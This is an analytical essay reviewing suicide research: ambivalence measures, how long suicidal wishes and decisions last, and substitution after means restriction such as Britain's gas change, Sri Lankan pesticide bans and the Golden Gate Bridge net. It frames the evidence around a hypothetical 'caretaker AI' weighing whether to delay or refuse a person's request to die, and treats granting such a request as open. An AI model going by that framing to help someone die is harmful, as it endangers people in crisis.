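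About 3% of the people in the Minnesota records died at their first known attempt. Adding deaths in that proportion to the Philadelphia group would raise the share who still wished to die from 21.6% to about 24%, assuming that everyone who died would have gone on wishing to die. Adding people who died without reaching a doctor would raise it further. Even so, timing and fear of detention probably distort these figures more than missing deaths do.

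### How researchers measure ambivalence

Because so many survivors fall in the middle category, it matters a good deal what that category includes. Many researchers have treated the wish to live and the wish to die as separate, so that each can be strong or weak. Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck did this in 1977 with patients in hospital after a suicide attempt. They found that patients whose wish to die was greater than their wish to live had been more intent on dying during the attempt.

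Brown and colleagues (2005), in *The Internal Struggle*, turned the two wishes into one number. Clinicians at a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Philadelphia rated each wish as absent (0), weak (1) or moderate to strong (2). The researchers then subtracted the wish to live from the wish to die, which gives these scores:

| | No wish to live | Weak wish to live | Moderate to strong wish to live |
|---|---|---|---|
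| **No wish to die** | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **Weak wish to die** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Moderate to strong wish to die** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers had scores for 5,814 patients and followed them for a median of 10 years, during which 44 died by suicide. Patients who scored 2 died by suicide at about 6.5 times the rate of everyone else, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.6. The index still predicted suicide after the researchers allowed for earlier attempts, psychiatric hospitalisation, depression and several other risk factors. It did not predict death from natural causes, which suggests it measured something specific to suicide.

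Only people with a definite wish to die and no wish to live can score 2, so the highest risk was among people who weren't ambivalent. Their absolute risk was still low. They died by suicide at 6.5 times the rate of the other patients, but since 0.8% of all the patients died by suicide, that comes to about 5% at most over the follow-up. This is lower than the 9.4% in the hospital group, probably because few of these patients had recently made an attempt.

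This result seems to conflict with the Winnipeg finding that ambivalent people were as likely to make another attempt as people who wished to be dead. But the two teams measured different outcomes over very different periods, so both findings could be right. Ambivalence may leave people at high risk of another attempt in the next few months and at lower risk of dying by suicide over ten years, though nobody has tested this in a single group.

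The index has a flaw that matters more for judging a request to die than for predicting suicide. Because it subtracts one rating from the other, a score of 0 can mean that a person has strong wishes both to live and to die, or that they have neither wish. The first person is in turmoil, while the second may be numb or indifferent. Keeping the ratings separate preserves this difference. *Expanding the Measurement of Suicidal Desire* uses separate ratings, each from 0 to 8, of how much people want to live "right now" and how much they want to die. *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances*, which is written for clinicians, recommends a similar pair of ratings, repeated over time, with questions about the reasons behind each.

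The reported rate of ambivalence depends on the question asked. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* reports ambivalence in 85.4% of 888 people who had made an attempt. Teismann and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of suicidal people said they had at some time debated whether to live or die. The share is lower when the question concerns the attempt itself. In the lecture slides *Schwierige psychiatrisch-psychotherapeutische Behandlungskonstellationen*, Teismann reports that, of 106 people, 53 were ambivalent at the time of their latest attempt, 43 had no wish to live and 10 had no wish to die.

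In 2024 Teismann and two co-authors surveyed the existing research on suicidal ambivalence in a scoping review. They found 28 articles, published from 1977 to 2023, but no clear definition of the term or agreed way to measure it. They still concluded that ambivalence is common among people thinking about suicide and seems to be present before, during and after an attempt.

Ambivalence has no settled definition, and this affects what we can conclude from finding it. Teismann, Britton and Forkmann propose a model in which ambivalence includes switching rapidly between motives as well as wanting both things at once. A man who wants to die every night and to live every morning is ambivalent on their account, though he never wants both at the same moment. They also count reasons not to die, such as fear of pain, alongside reasons to live. An observer who asks only once, or who doesn't ask why,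 could easily mistake one of these states for another.

### Is the wish to live the truer one?

The best argument for saying that an ambivalent person really wants to live, and that whoever stops them is doing what they want, is based on what each wish is for. *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality* covers text messages that young people sent to a helpline. One wrote: "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die". Others wrote that they wanted the pain to end or their problems solved.

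Someone in that position wants death as a means of ending the pain, and would no longer want it if the pain ended some other way. Their wish to live doesn't depend on the pain in the same way, so it would remain. That is a reasonable sense in which the wish to live is "truer", and it is close to Brandt's test of what a person would choose with full information and all their desires in view.

The argument works only if something other than death can end the pain. If nothing else can, the person has to choose between a painful life and death, and knowing that they would prefer a life without pain doesn't help. The argument also doesn't apply to people who have no wish to live when they act, which was true of 43 of the 106 people in Teismann's slides.

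People sometimes stay alive for reasons other than a wish to live. The reasons Teismann and colleagues list include fear of dying, a religious ban on suicide, and not wanting to look like a coward. A woman who stays alive only because dying frightens her is ambivalent in their sense, but that doesn't make her wish to die less genuine. Other reasons on the list, such as wanting to be there for a daughter, are much better evidence of what the person values.

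A person who wants to die may also want to live, but that alone doesn't show which wish is mistaken. Many people who leave a marriage or a country also want to stay, and we don't usually conclude that they really wanted to stay. Ambivalence does give others a good reason to wait and ask more.

*Surviving moment to moment* (Bergmans, Gordon and Eynan, 2017) describes such waiting through interviews with eight women in Toronto who had each made between 2 and 21 suicide attempts. At times the women were more drawn to dying than to living, and decided only not to die at that moment. At other times they leaned towards life and decided, for the moment, to live. Getting through the first kind of decision helped prepare them for the second. This in-between state tormented them, but it also helped keep them alive, because they could put off dying without committing to a life they didn't yet believe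 in.

All eight women had completed a therapy programme for people with repeated attempts, and the interviewer already knew them through clinical work. Their accounts therefore show how the wish to live can grow in people who stay alive and get help, but not how often it does. But while they were recovering, the women kept suicide in the back of their minds as an option, and that seems to have helped make it bearable to go on. If so, a caretaker AI that permanently refused a request to die would take away something that helped them, while one that delayed its answer would not.

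## How long suicidal wishes and decisions last

If a caretaker AI delays its answer to a request to die, how long it should wait depends on how long suicidal wishes last. Some researchers interview people soon after a suicide attempt and ask how long they had been thinking about it. Others send people short phone surveys several times a day for weeks and track how the answers change. Both methods give short times, often minutes or a few hours. But someone whose latest wish to die began ten minutes before an attempt may have had the same wish many times before.

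### Interviews after an attempt

Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt, to limit errors of memory. Thirty-nine patients (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first current thought of suicide and the attempt. Sixty-one (74.4%) said they had acted within ten minutes of deciding to attempt suicide. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

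For an earlier American study, *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001), Simon, Swann and colleagues interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston, Texas, after medically serious attempts. They asked only how long before the attempt each person had decided on it. Of those interviewed, 24% said less than five minutes. Seven people said one second, probably meaning there was no gap at all. According to Means Matter, another 47% said an hour or less, so nearly three in ten had decided more than an hour before they acted.

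Cáceda, Carbajal and colleagues (2020), in *Slower perception of time in depressed and suicidal patients*, questioned 57 adults who had recently attempted suicide. About 40% had made the attempt less than five minutes after deciding to. The times fell into two clusters, which the news site ScienceAlert gives as under five minutes and over three hours, so an average would describe hardly anyone in the study.

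| Study | People interviewed | Starting point | How many acted quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | 82 psychiatric hospital patients | First current thought | 47.6% within 10 minutes |
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | The same 82 patients | Decision | 74.4% within 10 minutes |
| Simon and colleagues | 153 people aged 13 to 34 | Decision | 24% in under 5 minutes |
| Cáceda and colleagues | 57 adults | Decision | About 40% in under 5 minutes |

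People who acted quickly tended to be less intent on dying. In Innsbruck, patients who took more than ten minutes to act averaged 17.2 on the Suicide Intent Scale, compared with 13.1 for the rest. In Houston, 17% of those who had expected to die had acted within five minutes of deciding, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. So the figures for short deliberation apply least to people with the strongest wish to die, whose requests a caretaker AI would find hardest to refuse.

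People who were depressed were also less likely to have acted quickly. Of the 130 people in Houston who scored as depressed in the week before the attempt, 20% had acted within five minutes, compared with half of the 20 who did not. Simon and colleagues suggest that some attempts grow out of depression and planning, and others out of conflict and poor control of aggressive impulses. If that is right, the two reasons for calling a wish to die a mistake, that it was sudden and that depression distorted it, will often apply to different people.

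Of the 82 patients in Innsbruck, 80 said they could have contacted somebody between the first thought and the attempt, and 63 did have some contact, mostly by phone. But only 16 told anyone that they wished to die. A person who asks an AI to let them die has put the wish into words and is waiting for a reply, which most of the people behind the ten-minute figure did not do.

### Where to start the clock

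A short gap between thought and act doesn't mean that the thought was new. In Innsbruck, 54 of the 82 patients had attempted suicide before, including 27 of the 39 who reported a gap of ten minutes or less. Only 12 of the 82, about one in seven, reported so short a gap before a first attempt, and some of them may well have had suicidal thoughts in earlier years without acting on them.

The Houston figures are similar. Of the 36 people who acted within five minutes of deciding, 15 had made an earlier attempt, and 14 had told someone they were considering suicide or had left clues. Simon and colleagues think these 14 probably did so before deciding.

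In *The forever decision* (2024), Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues interviewed 27 adults in the Netherlands who had attempted suicide within the past year, and asked about their whole suicidal history instead of the last episode. All 27 had had suicidal thoughts earlier in life, starting at a median age of 15, and their average age at the interview was 33. Most had first considered how they would do it years before the attempt (median six years). More than half had made some preparation long in advance, such as writing goodbye letters, listing passwords for relatives, or avoiding planning holidays with friends.

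Those 27 people are not typical of everyone who attempts suicide. The researchers found them through a suicide prevention platform and several mental health organisations. At the time of the attempt, 25 were receiving psychological care, and 23 had made more than one attempt, so people with long histories are surely over-represented. Still, their accounts don't contradict the ten-minute figures. A man who has thought about leaving his job for three years may hand in his notice five minutes after a row with his manager. He could truthfully say both that he decided in five minutes and that he had wanted to leave for years.

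Memory also introduces errors. Survivors may want to make the attempt look more or less serious than it was, which Deisenhammer and colleagues regard as possibly a bigger problem than forgetting. People who have thought about dying on and off for months may not be able to say when they decided. Their sense of time may also be distorted. When Cáceda and colleagues tested how people judged short intervals, time seemed to pass more slowly for those with more severe suicidal thoughts, regardless of how depressed they were. If the same thing happens during a crisis, a patient could report ten minutes as half an hour.

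Like the follow-up studies, the interviews leave out everyone who died, and researchers disagree about whether quick decisions are more or less common among those people than among survivors.

### The dispute over impulsive suicide

Millner, Lee and colleagues note in *Are suicide attempters more impulsive than suicide ideators?* that, for more than a century, writers have cited impulsiveness as a key factor in suicide attempts. If many attempts were impulsive, the argument from changed minds would be considerably stronger, because a wish that appears suddenly and leads to an act within minutes looks more like a lapse than a judgement.

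Anestis, Soberay and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering the Link Between Impulsivity and Suicidal Behavior*, argued that suicidal behaviour is "rarely if ever impulsive" because it is too frightening and physically distressing for anyone to do without forethought. They pooled studies of suicidal behaviour and impulsivity as a personality trait, and found only a small link between the two. They also reviewed studies of particular attempts and concluded that researchers had not managed to measure how impulsive an attempt was.

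According to the Military Suicide Research Consortium's *What Role Does Impulsivity Play in Suicide?*, impulsiveness is linked to suicide because impulsive people tend to go through more painful and frightening experiences over a lifetime, and these wear down the ordinary fear of being hurt. On this view, impulsiveness has its effect over years, so a suicidal person's impulsiveness doesn't show that they decided on the spur of the moment.

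The Innsbruck results fit part of this critique. Patients who acted within ten minutes scored about the same on a standard trait impulsivity questionnaire as those who took longer. So a quick attempt doesn't indicate that someone is impulsive by nature, and knowing that someone is generally cautious doesn't show that they have carefully considered their wish to die.

But the trait result doesn't show that quick attempts involve forethought, because cautious people sometimes do sudden things. Cáceda still holds the older view. He told Dolan (2021), in *Perception of time slowing may influence the suicidal process*, that a considerable number of people attempt suicide impulsively, and that about half do so within ten minutes of deciding. Simon and colleagues had already considered the objection that people might plan in advance and decide only at the last moment, and replied that a gap of less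 than five minutes between deciding and acting suggests the act did not come from a plan. That reply isn't convincing, because the gap doesn't show what the person had thought about in the preceding months.

A better defence of the older view starts from a different meaning of "impulsive". *Cognition As a Therapeutic Target in the Suicidal Patient Approach*, a review article, points out that impulsivity has several dimensions, some of which may matter more for suicide than others. One is the tendency to choose whatever brings relief soonest. A person could plan a suicide for weeks and still be choosing this way, if the whole plan is aimed at ending the suffering they feel now. This is close to Richard Brandt's worry about present pain crowding out future goods, which long deliberation does not answer.

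Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an impulsive attempt. Bagge, Littlefield and Lee, in *Correlates of proximal premeditation among recently hospitalized suicide attempters*, note that researchers have no standard way of assessing this. They therefore separated how long a person had contemplated the attempt, how much they had planned and how quickly they had decided to act. The evidence is fairly consistent once these are separated, since many people decide quickly and many of them have thought about suicide for years.

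Quick decisions give a caretaker AI reason to wait, even when the wish behind them is old. Someone who decided ten minutes ago hasn't had a chance to reconsider that decision, whatever they thought before. After a night or a week, the AI would learn whether the decision had lasted, but much less about the older wish, which may have come and gone for years.

### Surveys by phone

Phone surveys avoid much of the problem with memory because people report what they feel at that moment. In this method, called ecological momentary assessment, an app prompts each person several times a day to rate, for example, how much they want to die by suicide right now. Researchers then use the ratings to work out how long periods of high ratings last.

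Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* describes an early study that used handheld computers, about fifteen years before the newer one. A team led by the Harvard psychologist Matthew Nock found that most volunteers' suicidal thoughts had passed within an hour, but the volunteers reported those durations afterwards, and the team took no readings within the hour. In 2017 Evan Kleiman, Nock and others published two phone studies that found suicidal thoughts change rapidly, and later work has supported this.

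The most detailed study so far is *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, by Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023). They recruited 105 adults online who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week and followed them for 42 days. The participants completed 20,255 surveys. In each one, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to kill themselves (desire) and how strongly they intended to (intent).

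The app sent regular surveys five times a day. On up to four days a week, it also sent bursts of six surveys spaced ten minutes apart. This let the researchers see what they would have concluded if they had asked less often.

Overall, periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Desire lasted longer than intent. A person's current desire helped to predict their desire for about the next 20 hours, but their current intent predicted later intent for only two or three hours. Rises in desire also tended to come before rises in intent, rather than the reverse. Wanting to die therefore seems to be a slower, more persistent state, with short peaks when the person is about to act on it.

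### Why the interval between surveys matters

Suppose that at nine in the morning a woman strongly wants to die. She feels better by ten, but the desire returns just as strongly at one. If researchers ask her only at nine and at one, she gives two high ratings, and the desire seems to have lasted at least four hours. If they ask every ten minutes, they see that it lifted in between.

Coppersmith and colleagues divided each scale into low (0 to 3), mild (4 to 7) and severe (8 to 10), and estimated how long people stayed in one state before moving to another. They made these estimates for the whole data set, and separately for surveys more than an hour and a half apart and surveys closer together than that.

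| State | Surveys far apart | All surveys | Surveys close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe desire | 9.5 hours | 3.0 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Mild desire | 5.6 hours | 1.9 hours | 50 minutes |
| Severe intent | 9.4 hours | 3.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Mild intent | 4.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 30 minutes |

The estimates are based on how often people change state. If someone in the severe range has a steady chance of about 11% of leaving it in any ten minutes, the average stay is about 1.4 hours. For the average to be 9.5 hours, that chance would have to be less than 2%. Surveys taken hours apart miss when someone leaves the severe range and returns between surveys, so they make leaving look rarer than it is.

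The researchers conclude that frequent sampling is needed to capture how fast suicidal thinking changes. That seems right, but the shortest estimate isn't necessarily the most accurate. People who feel much the same from one minute to the next may still answer 8, then 7, then 8 again, and each drop to 7 counts as leaving the severe state. Frequent surveys record more of these small changes, which shortens the estimated stay in that state. Few people would call even a real drop from 8 to 7 the end of a wish to die, and the researchers themselves describe the three bands as arbitrary.

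For participants who rarely felt any desire or intent, the researchers also calculated, without using a model, how long each rating took to return to its usual level. The median was 1.2 hours for desire and about 50 minutes for intent, similar to the model's estimates. The researchers left out episodes that were under way at bedtime and over by the next day, so some longer ones may be missing.

The averages also combine people whose usual levels of desire differed. For 59 of the 105 participants, their most common answer to the question about desire was zero. The other 46 usually had some desire to die by suicide, and a short episode was a rise above that level followed by a return to it. Their wish looks most like a lasting one, and we can learn little about how long it lasts from the figure of one to three hours.

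### Episodes and tendencies

An episode is one unbroken stretch in which the wish to die is present, and a tendency is a pattern of the wish coming back. Someone who wants to die for two hours on the night a relationship ends, and never again, has had one short episode. Someone who wants to die for two hours every evening for five years has had more than 1,800 episodes of the same length. A caretaker AI that waited until morning would find in both cases that the wish had passed.

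Most of the people in the phone study were closer to the second case. The median participant reported 1,825 days with suicidal thoughts over their lifetime, the equivalent of five years, and about two-thirds had attempted suicide before. In the same model that gave three hours for severe desire, the low state lasted 19 hours on average before desire rose again. Whether a recurring wish like this counts as transient depends on whether the stated period covers one episode or the whole series.

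A changeable wish also doesn't mean that the person is safe. Witte, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *Variability in Suicidal Ideation*, asked 108 people to complete a questionnaire every day for four weeks. How much their suicidal thoughts varied was the only significant predictor of whether they had attempted suicide in the past; the intensity and duration of the thoughts were not significant predictors. The attempts had already happened, so the study can't show that variability leads to them, but it doesn't support the idea that a wish that comes and goes is mild. Teismann and colleagues suggest that the fluctuation may be ambivalence spread over time.

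A person's view between episodes matters more for judging a request than how long each episode lasts. Someone who gets a severe migraine every week is free of pain most of the time, and a doctor deciding on treatment would usually rely on their opinion of the condition on a good day. A person with recurring suicidal episodes might say on a good day that the wish frightens them and that they want help to resist it. Or they might say that they can see no end to the episodes and don't want to go on living with them. The first answer is a strong reason to refuse a request made during an episode, while the second is a judgement about their whole life that would remain after the episode had passed.

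The phone surveys researchers have run can't distinguish these two people, because the questions are about how the person feels "right now". They are also about wanting to kill oneself, which is narrower than wishing to be dead. Someone who hopes a doctor will help them die in a few months might truthfully answer zero to both questions at every prompt for six weeks. A caretaker AI would have to ask at several times, including calm ones, and ask what the person thinks of the wishes they have at other times.

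The interviews are with hospital patients and other people who had recently attempted suicide. Coppersmith and colleagues advertised for people who had experienced "difficult emotions", and their participants were 29 years old on average. None of the teams was looking for people who had made a considered request to die, and the durations of those people's wishes and decisions may be quite different.

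Some evidence suggests that the length of a suicidal process varies with the reason behind it. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* compares people whose suicidal thoughts began on the day of the attempt with people who had had them longer. Family and relationship problems were more common motives in the same-day group, while pain from illness was more common among those who had been thinking about suicide longest. A quarrel may look different by the next morning, but the pain of a chronic illness will usually still be there, so a waiting period that suits someone who has just quarrelled could be of very little use to an AI in judging a request from someone in chronic pain.

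## What happens when a method becomes unavailable

Follow-up studies and interviews can't include the people who died, but researchers can learn something about them from means restriction. When a method becomes unavailable, some of the people who would have used it may stay alive, and the number of suicides falls.

Suppose a method accounts for 1,000 deaths a year and then disappears. If everyone who would have used it has a fixed wish to die and can turn to another method, there will be 1,000 extra deaths by other methods and the total will stay the same, which is complete substitution. If there are only 400 extra deaths by other methods, the total falls by 600 and substitution is 40%. Counting the extra deaths is hard because it requires an estimate of how many people would have died by other methods if the first method had stayed available.

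### Britain's gas supply

The gas piped into British homes used to be poisonous, and in 1958 it accounted for half of all suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then gradually replaced it with non-poisonous gas, for reasons unrelated to suicide. This makes the change a natural experiment, an event that alters people's circumstances much as a researcher might have done on purpose.

*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) gives suicide totals for 1963 and 1975 and puts the share due to gas in 1963 at 40%. *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, Lester's review of research on access to methods, reports Clarke and Mayhew's counts for 1958 and 1977.

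| Year | Suicides by domestic gas | Suicides by other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 | 5,714 |
| 1975 | almost none | about 3,690 | 3,693 |
| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

The amount of substitution depends heavily on the starting year. From 1958 to 1977, gas suicides fell by 2,629 and other suicides rose by 1,275, so substitution looks like 48%. From 1963 to 1975, it looks like about 11%.

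Most of the difference comes from the years between 1958 and 1963, when gas suicides fell by about 350 and other suicides rose by about 770. Even if everyone who would have used gas had turned to another method, that would account for less than half of the rise. Other suicides were probably increasing already, so 48% is too high. The 11% may be too low, because total suicides were at a high point in 1963.

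Suicides fell from about 12 per 100,000 people a year in 1963 to 7.5 in 1975, assuming populations of roughly 47 million and 49 million. The rate for gas fell from about 5 to almost nothing, while the rate for other methods hardly changed, at a little over 7.

*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) examined suicides in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. As the gas became less poisonous, gas suicides fell in every age and sex group. Kreitman thought that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced such changes. But suicides by other methods generally increased, in some groups markedly, so *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* goes too far in describing the British fall as happening without a compensatory increase.

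In *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000) found that the rise in suicides by other methods varied between groups. Among women and younger men, more deaths by one other method partly offset the fall in gas suicides. Among older men, suicides by that method rose only slightly, and suicides by all the remaining methods fell. The change in the gas supply can't easily explain a fall in non-gas suicides, so something else was probably also helping older men.

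Other trends may have pushed the number of suicides up. Unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971 while the suicide rate fell, contrary to earlier British experience. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found that unemployment and suicide by methods other than gas moved closely together from 1955 to 1980, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't show that unemployment caused the deaths, because any two things that both rise over 25 years tend to correlate strongly. But rising unemployment is a plausible reason why suicides by other methods might have increased even if the gas had stayed toxic.

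### Countries where the total didn't fall

Many other countries also changed their gas supply, and the suicide rate rose in several of them. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) collected the figures in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*. The table shows the change in suicides per 100,000 people a year, with the middle column calculated by subtraction.

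| Country and period | Domestic gas | Other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −4.0 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −4.1 |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −1.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | −2.2 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Australia, 1960 to 1970 | −0.8 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Japan, 1969 to 1982 | −0.5 | +3.4 | +3.0 |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | −0.6 | +5.9 | +5.3 |

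In the Netherlands, suicide by other methods rose by about two and a half times as much as gas suicide fell. Substitution can add at most one death by another method for each gas death that didn't happen, so at least 2 of the extra 3.4 deaths per 100,000 must have had another cause. This reasoning applies even more strongly to Belgium and Japan, where gas had accounted for fewer than one in ten suicides. The change there was too small to show up in the total.

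Some people in these countries may still have switched to other methods. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that a general rise in suicide had masked the effect of the gas change in Scotland and the Netherlands, but they couldn't rule out substitution. Lester's own analysis found signs of substitution in the Netherlands and none in Scotland. Yet the Scottish figures in the table look the most like substitution, since suicides by other methods rose by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell.

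Lim and colleagues also tested for substitution by comparing 29 restrictions on poisons, including gas, pesticides and medicines. If substitution were complete, a larger fall in suicides by one method should go with an equally large rise in suicides by others, giving a slope of −1. They found a slope of −0.06, with a margin of error from −0.25 to 0.14.

This is weaker evidence against substitution than it seems. The typical restriction reduced deaths by the restricted method by about 1.2 per 100,000, while the middle half of the changes in deaths by other methods ranged from a fall of 2.2 to a rise of 1.7. Background changes of that size could easily hide substitution. The researchers also used the change in other methods to predict the change in the restricted one, and random variation in the predictor pulls the slope towards zero.

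Britain also provides a test of the opposite case, when gas suicide was becoming common. *Suicide epidemics* reports that the rate of gas suicide among men in England and Wales rose by 7.4 per 100,000 between 1919 and 1935. If these men had only been switching from other methods, the combined rate for those methods should have fallen by about as much. It fell by 0.9, and the total suicide rate rose by 29%. So it seems that most of the men who died by gas would not otherwise have died by suicide in those years, unless something else was raising the total at the same time.

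### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, 47 per 100,000 people a year, and about four in five suicides were by pesticide. The country had been banning the most toxic pesticides for some time, and it had 3,772 fewer suicides in 2005 than in 1995, a fall of 44%. It phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011.

Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to study the later bans. They projected the 2001–2010 trend to 2015 and compared it with what happened. The results for 2015 are below, with margins of error in brackets.

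| Type of suicide | Deaths as a share of the number expected | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 49% (40 to 62%) | 937 fewer (574 to 1,389) |
| By other methods | 123% (110 to 137%) | 394 more (188 to 578) |
| All suicides | 86% (79 to 94%) | 495 fewer (191 to 828) |

The rows don't add up exactly because each comes from a separate model. By these figures, substitution was about 42%. The paper's text gives a higher number of extra deaths by other methods, 645, which would put substitution at nearly 70%, but the lower number fits better with the fall in the total.

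The rate of suicide by other methods barely changed, from 9.9 per 100,000 in 2011 to 10.1 in 2015. On the earlier trend, it should have fallen to about 8, so there were several hundred extra deaths. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed most of this substitution.

The estimates also depend on the start date chosen for the ban. When Knipe and colleagues counted from 2008, total suicides in 2015 were 26% below the expected level instead of 14%. They argued that neither better health care nor falling unemployment could have produced such an abrupt change. That is fairly convincing for pesticide suicides, which halved in four years, but less so for total suicides, which fell more gradually.

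The extra deaths by other methods were mostly among men. In 2015, an estimated 362 were among men and 43 among women, and the figure for women could be due to chance. But the bans didn't necessarily work best for women in general. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* concludes that bans seem to have contributed to the fall among young men and older women, but may not be enough on their own to reduce the high rate among young women.

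### Barriers and the Golden Gate Bridge net

A barrier at one bridge leaves the same method available elsewhere, so people could simply go to another site. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 studies of such measures, all from high-income countries, and pools 16 of them. Most were about barriers at bridges, and a few were about cliffs and railways. The table gives the results for sites where a barrier or similar restriction was the only measure. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.5 would mean suicides had halved.

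| Where the deaths were counted | Rate after, divided by rate before | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The site itself | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| Other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| Other sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| Same method, all places | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| Other methods | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.22 |
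| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

Too and colleagues conclude that suicides probably do not simply move elsewhere. The evidence is strong for sites of the same type. The average site had about 4.9 suicides a year before the change, and comparison sites of the same type had about 3.1. If all the deaths that no longer happened at the first site had moved to the others, the rate there would have more than doubled, which is far outside the margin of error.

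The evidence is weaker for sites of a different or unspecified type, which had about 12 suicides a year. If the same number of deaths had moved there, their rate would have risen by a little under 40%, and the margin of error includes an increase that large. This calculation is rough because the averages come from overlapping but different sets of studies. Too and colleagues also couldn't adjust for population growth, which would make displacement look larger than it was.

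The ratio for all suicides can't show whether people substitute another site or method. In Australia, frequently used sites account for about 1% of all suicides, so the national total would hardly change even if every barrier worked perfectly and nobody substituted.

Short follow-up can also mislead. An earlier pooled analysis by some of the same researchers found more suicides at other sites after a barrier went up, but that result came mostly from one study in Toronto. When the Toronto researchers later included more years, they found no change at other sites.

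The newest figures come from the Golden Gate Bridge, where workers completed a net in January 2024. Branch's *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore* (2026) reports about 30 suicides a year at the bridge for decades, then 8 in 2024, 4 in 2025 (none from June to December) and one early in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *The Golden Gate Bridge's new suicide barrier works* (2026) reports declines of 73% in 2024 and 87% in 2025, which match those counts.

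Chance can't plausibly explain a change of that size. Four deaths in a year is consistent with an underlying rate of about 1 to 10 a year, well below 30. The baseline of 30 is right for recent decades, though the Los Angeles Times applies it to the bridge's whole history. Whitmer and Woods, in *Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier*, put the average for the first three decades at 4 to 11 a year.

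Staff at the bridge also stopped 94 people in 2025, about half the average before the net. If people had been arriving as often as before, staff would probably have stopped about as many. So fewer people seem to have been going there to die, but the bridge's records don't show what happened to those who stayed away. Some may have died elsewhere, and two years is a short time to detect that in the figures for a whole region.

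### Four explanations for a fall

Suppose that 100 people would have died by a method that is no longer available, and that the total number of suicides falls by 60. There are at least four ways this could have happened:

- The wish passed. Sixty people no longer wanted to die by the time they could have found another way.
- The obstacle was enough to stop them. Sixty people still wanted to die, but found the alternatives too difficult or too frightening.
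- They survived. All 100 attempted suicide in some other way, and 60 lived.
- Something else changed. All 100 died by other methods, but an improving economy or better treatment prevented 60 other suicides in the same period.

The number of deaths is the same in all four cases, but transient wishes explain the fall only in the first. The people in the second group may have had a lasting wish that was too weak to overcome the obstacle. Those in the third group still wanted to die when they made the new attempt, and finding out what happened to their wish afterwards requires follow-up studies. In the fourth case, the fall has nothing to do with the people whose method became unavailable.

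There is good evidence that in some places suicides fell partly because people still attempted suicide but survived. In Western Samoa, suicides rose after a pesticide was introduced and fell after it was banned, but suicide attempts did not follow this pattern. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients admitted to hospital for deliberate self-poisoning. After the most hazardous pesticides were banned, the share of these patients who had taken pesticides fell by 18%, and a much smaller proportion of the pesticide patients died. So at least some deaths were prevented because people survived harming themselves, not because they no longer wanted to.

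Before the net existed, Whitmer and Woods estimated its effect by assuming that every person it stopped would attempt suicide in some other way, and that 12 to 13% of those who survived would later die by suicide, as in the Swedish and Finnish follow-up studies. They still expected about 286 fewer deaths over 20 years. A large fall in suicides is therefore possible even if nobody's wish to die has passed by the time they find another method.

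The effect of obstacles is harder to measure, because someone put off by one may never come to anyone's attention. Clarke and Mayhew thought the British data showed that people choose suicide when they have a means that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Gunnell and colleagues also stress the importance of whether the person finds the alternatives acceptable. On either account, a person could want to die for years and never act on it. Whitmer and Woods cite interviews with seven people who survived an attempt at the Golden Gate Bridge, four of whom said they would not have attempted suicide anywhere else. This shows a strong attachment to one place or method, but not how long the wish to die lasted.

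The best argument that many of the wishes did pass is that the fall in British suicides lasted. If the gas change had only delayed suicides by a year, the total would have dipped and then recovered. Instead, there were about 2,000 fewer suicides in 1975 than in 1963, and the total was still low in 1977. So the change prevented many suicides rather than just postponing them.

Suicides can fall and stay down after a method becomes unavailable, even if the wish to die keeps returning. In the phone surveys, strong wishes to die often lasted only a few hours and then came back. If getting round an obstacle takes longer than an episode lasts, it can stop someone from acting in every episode for years. Suicide statistics don't distinguish that person from someone who recovered after one bad night.

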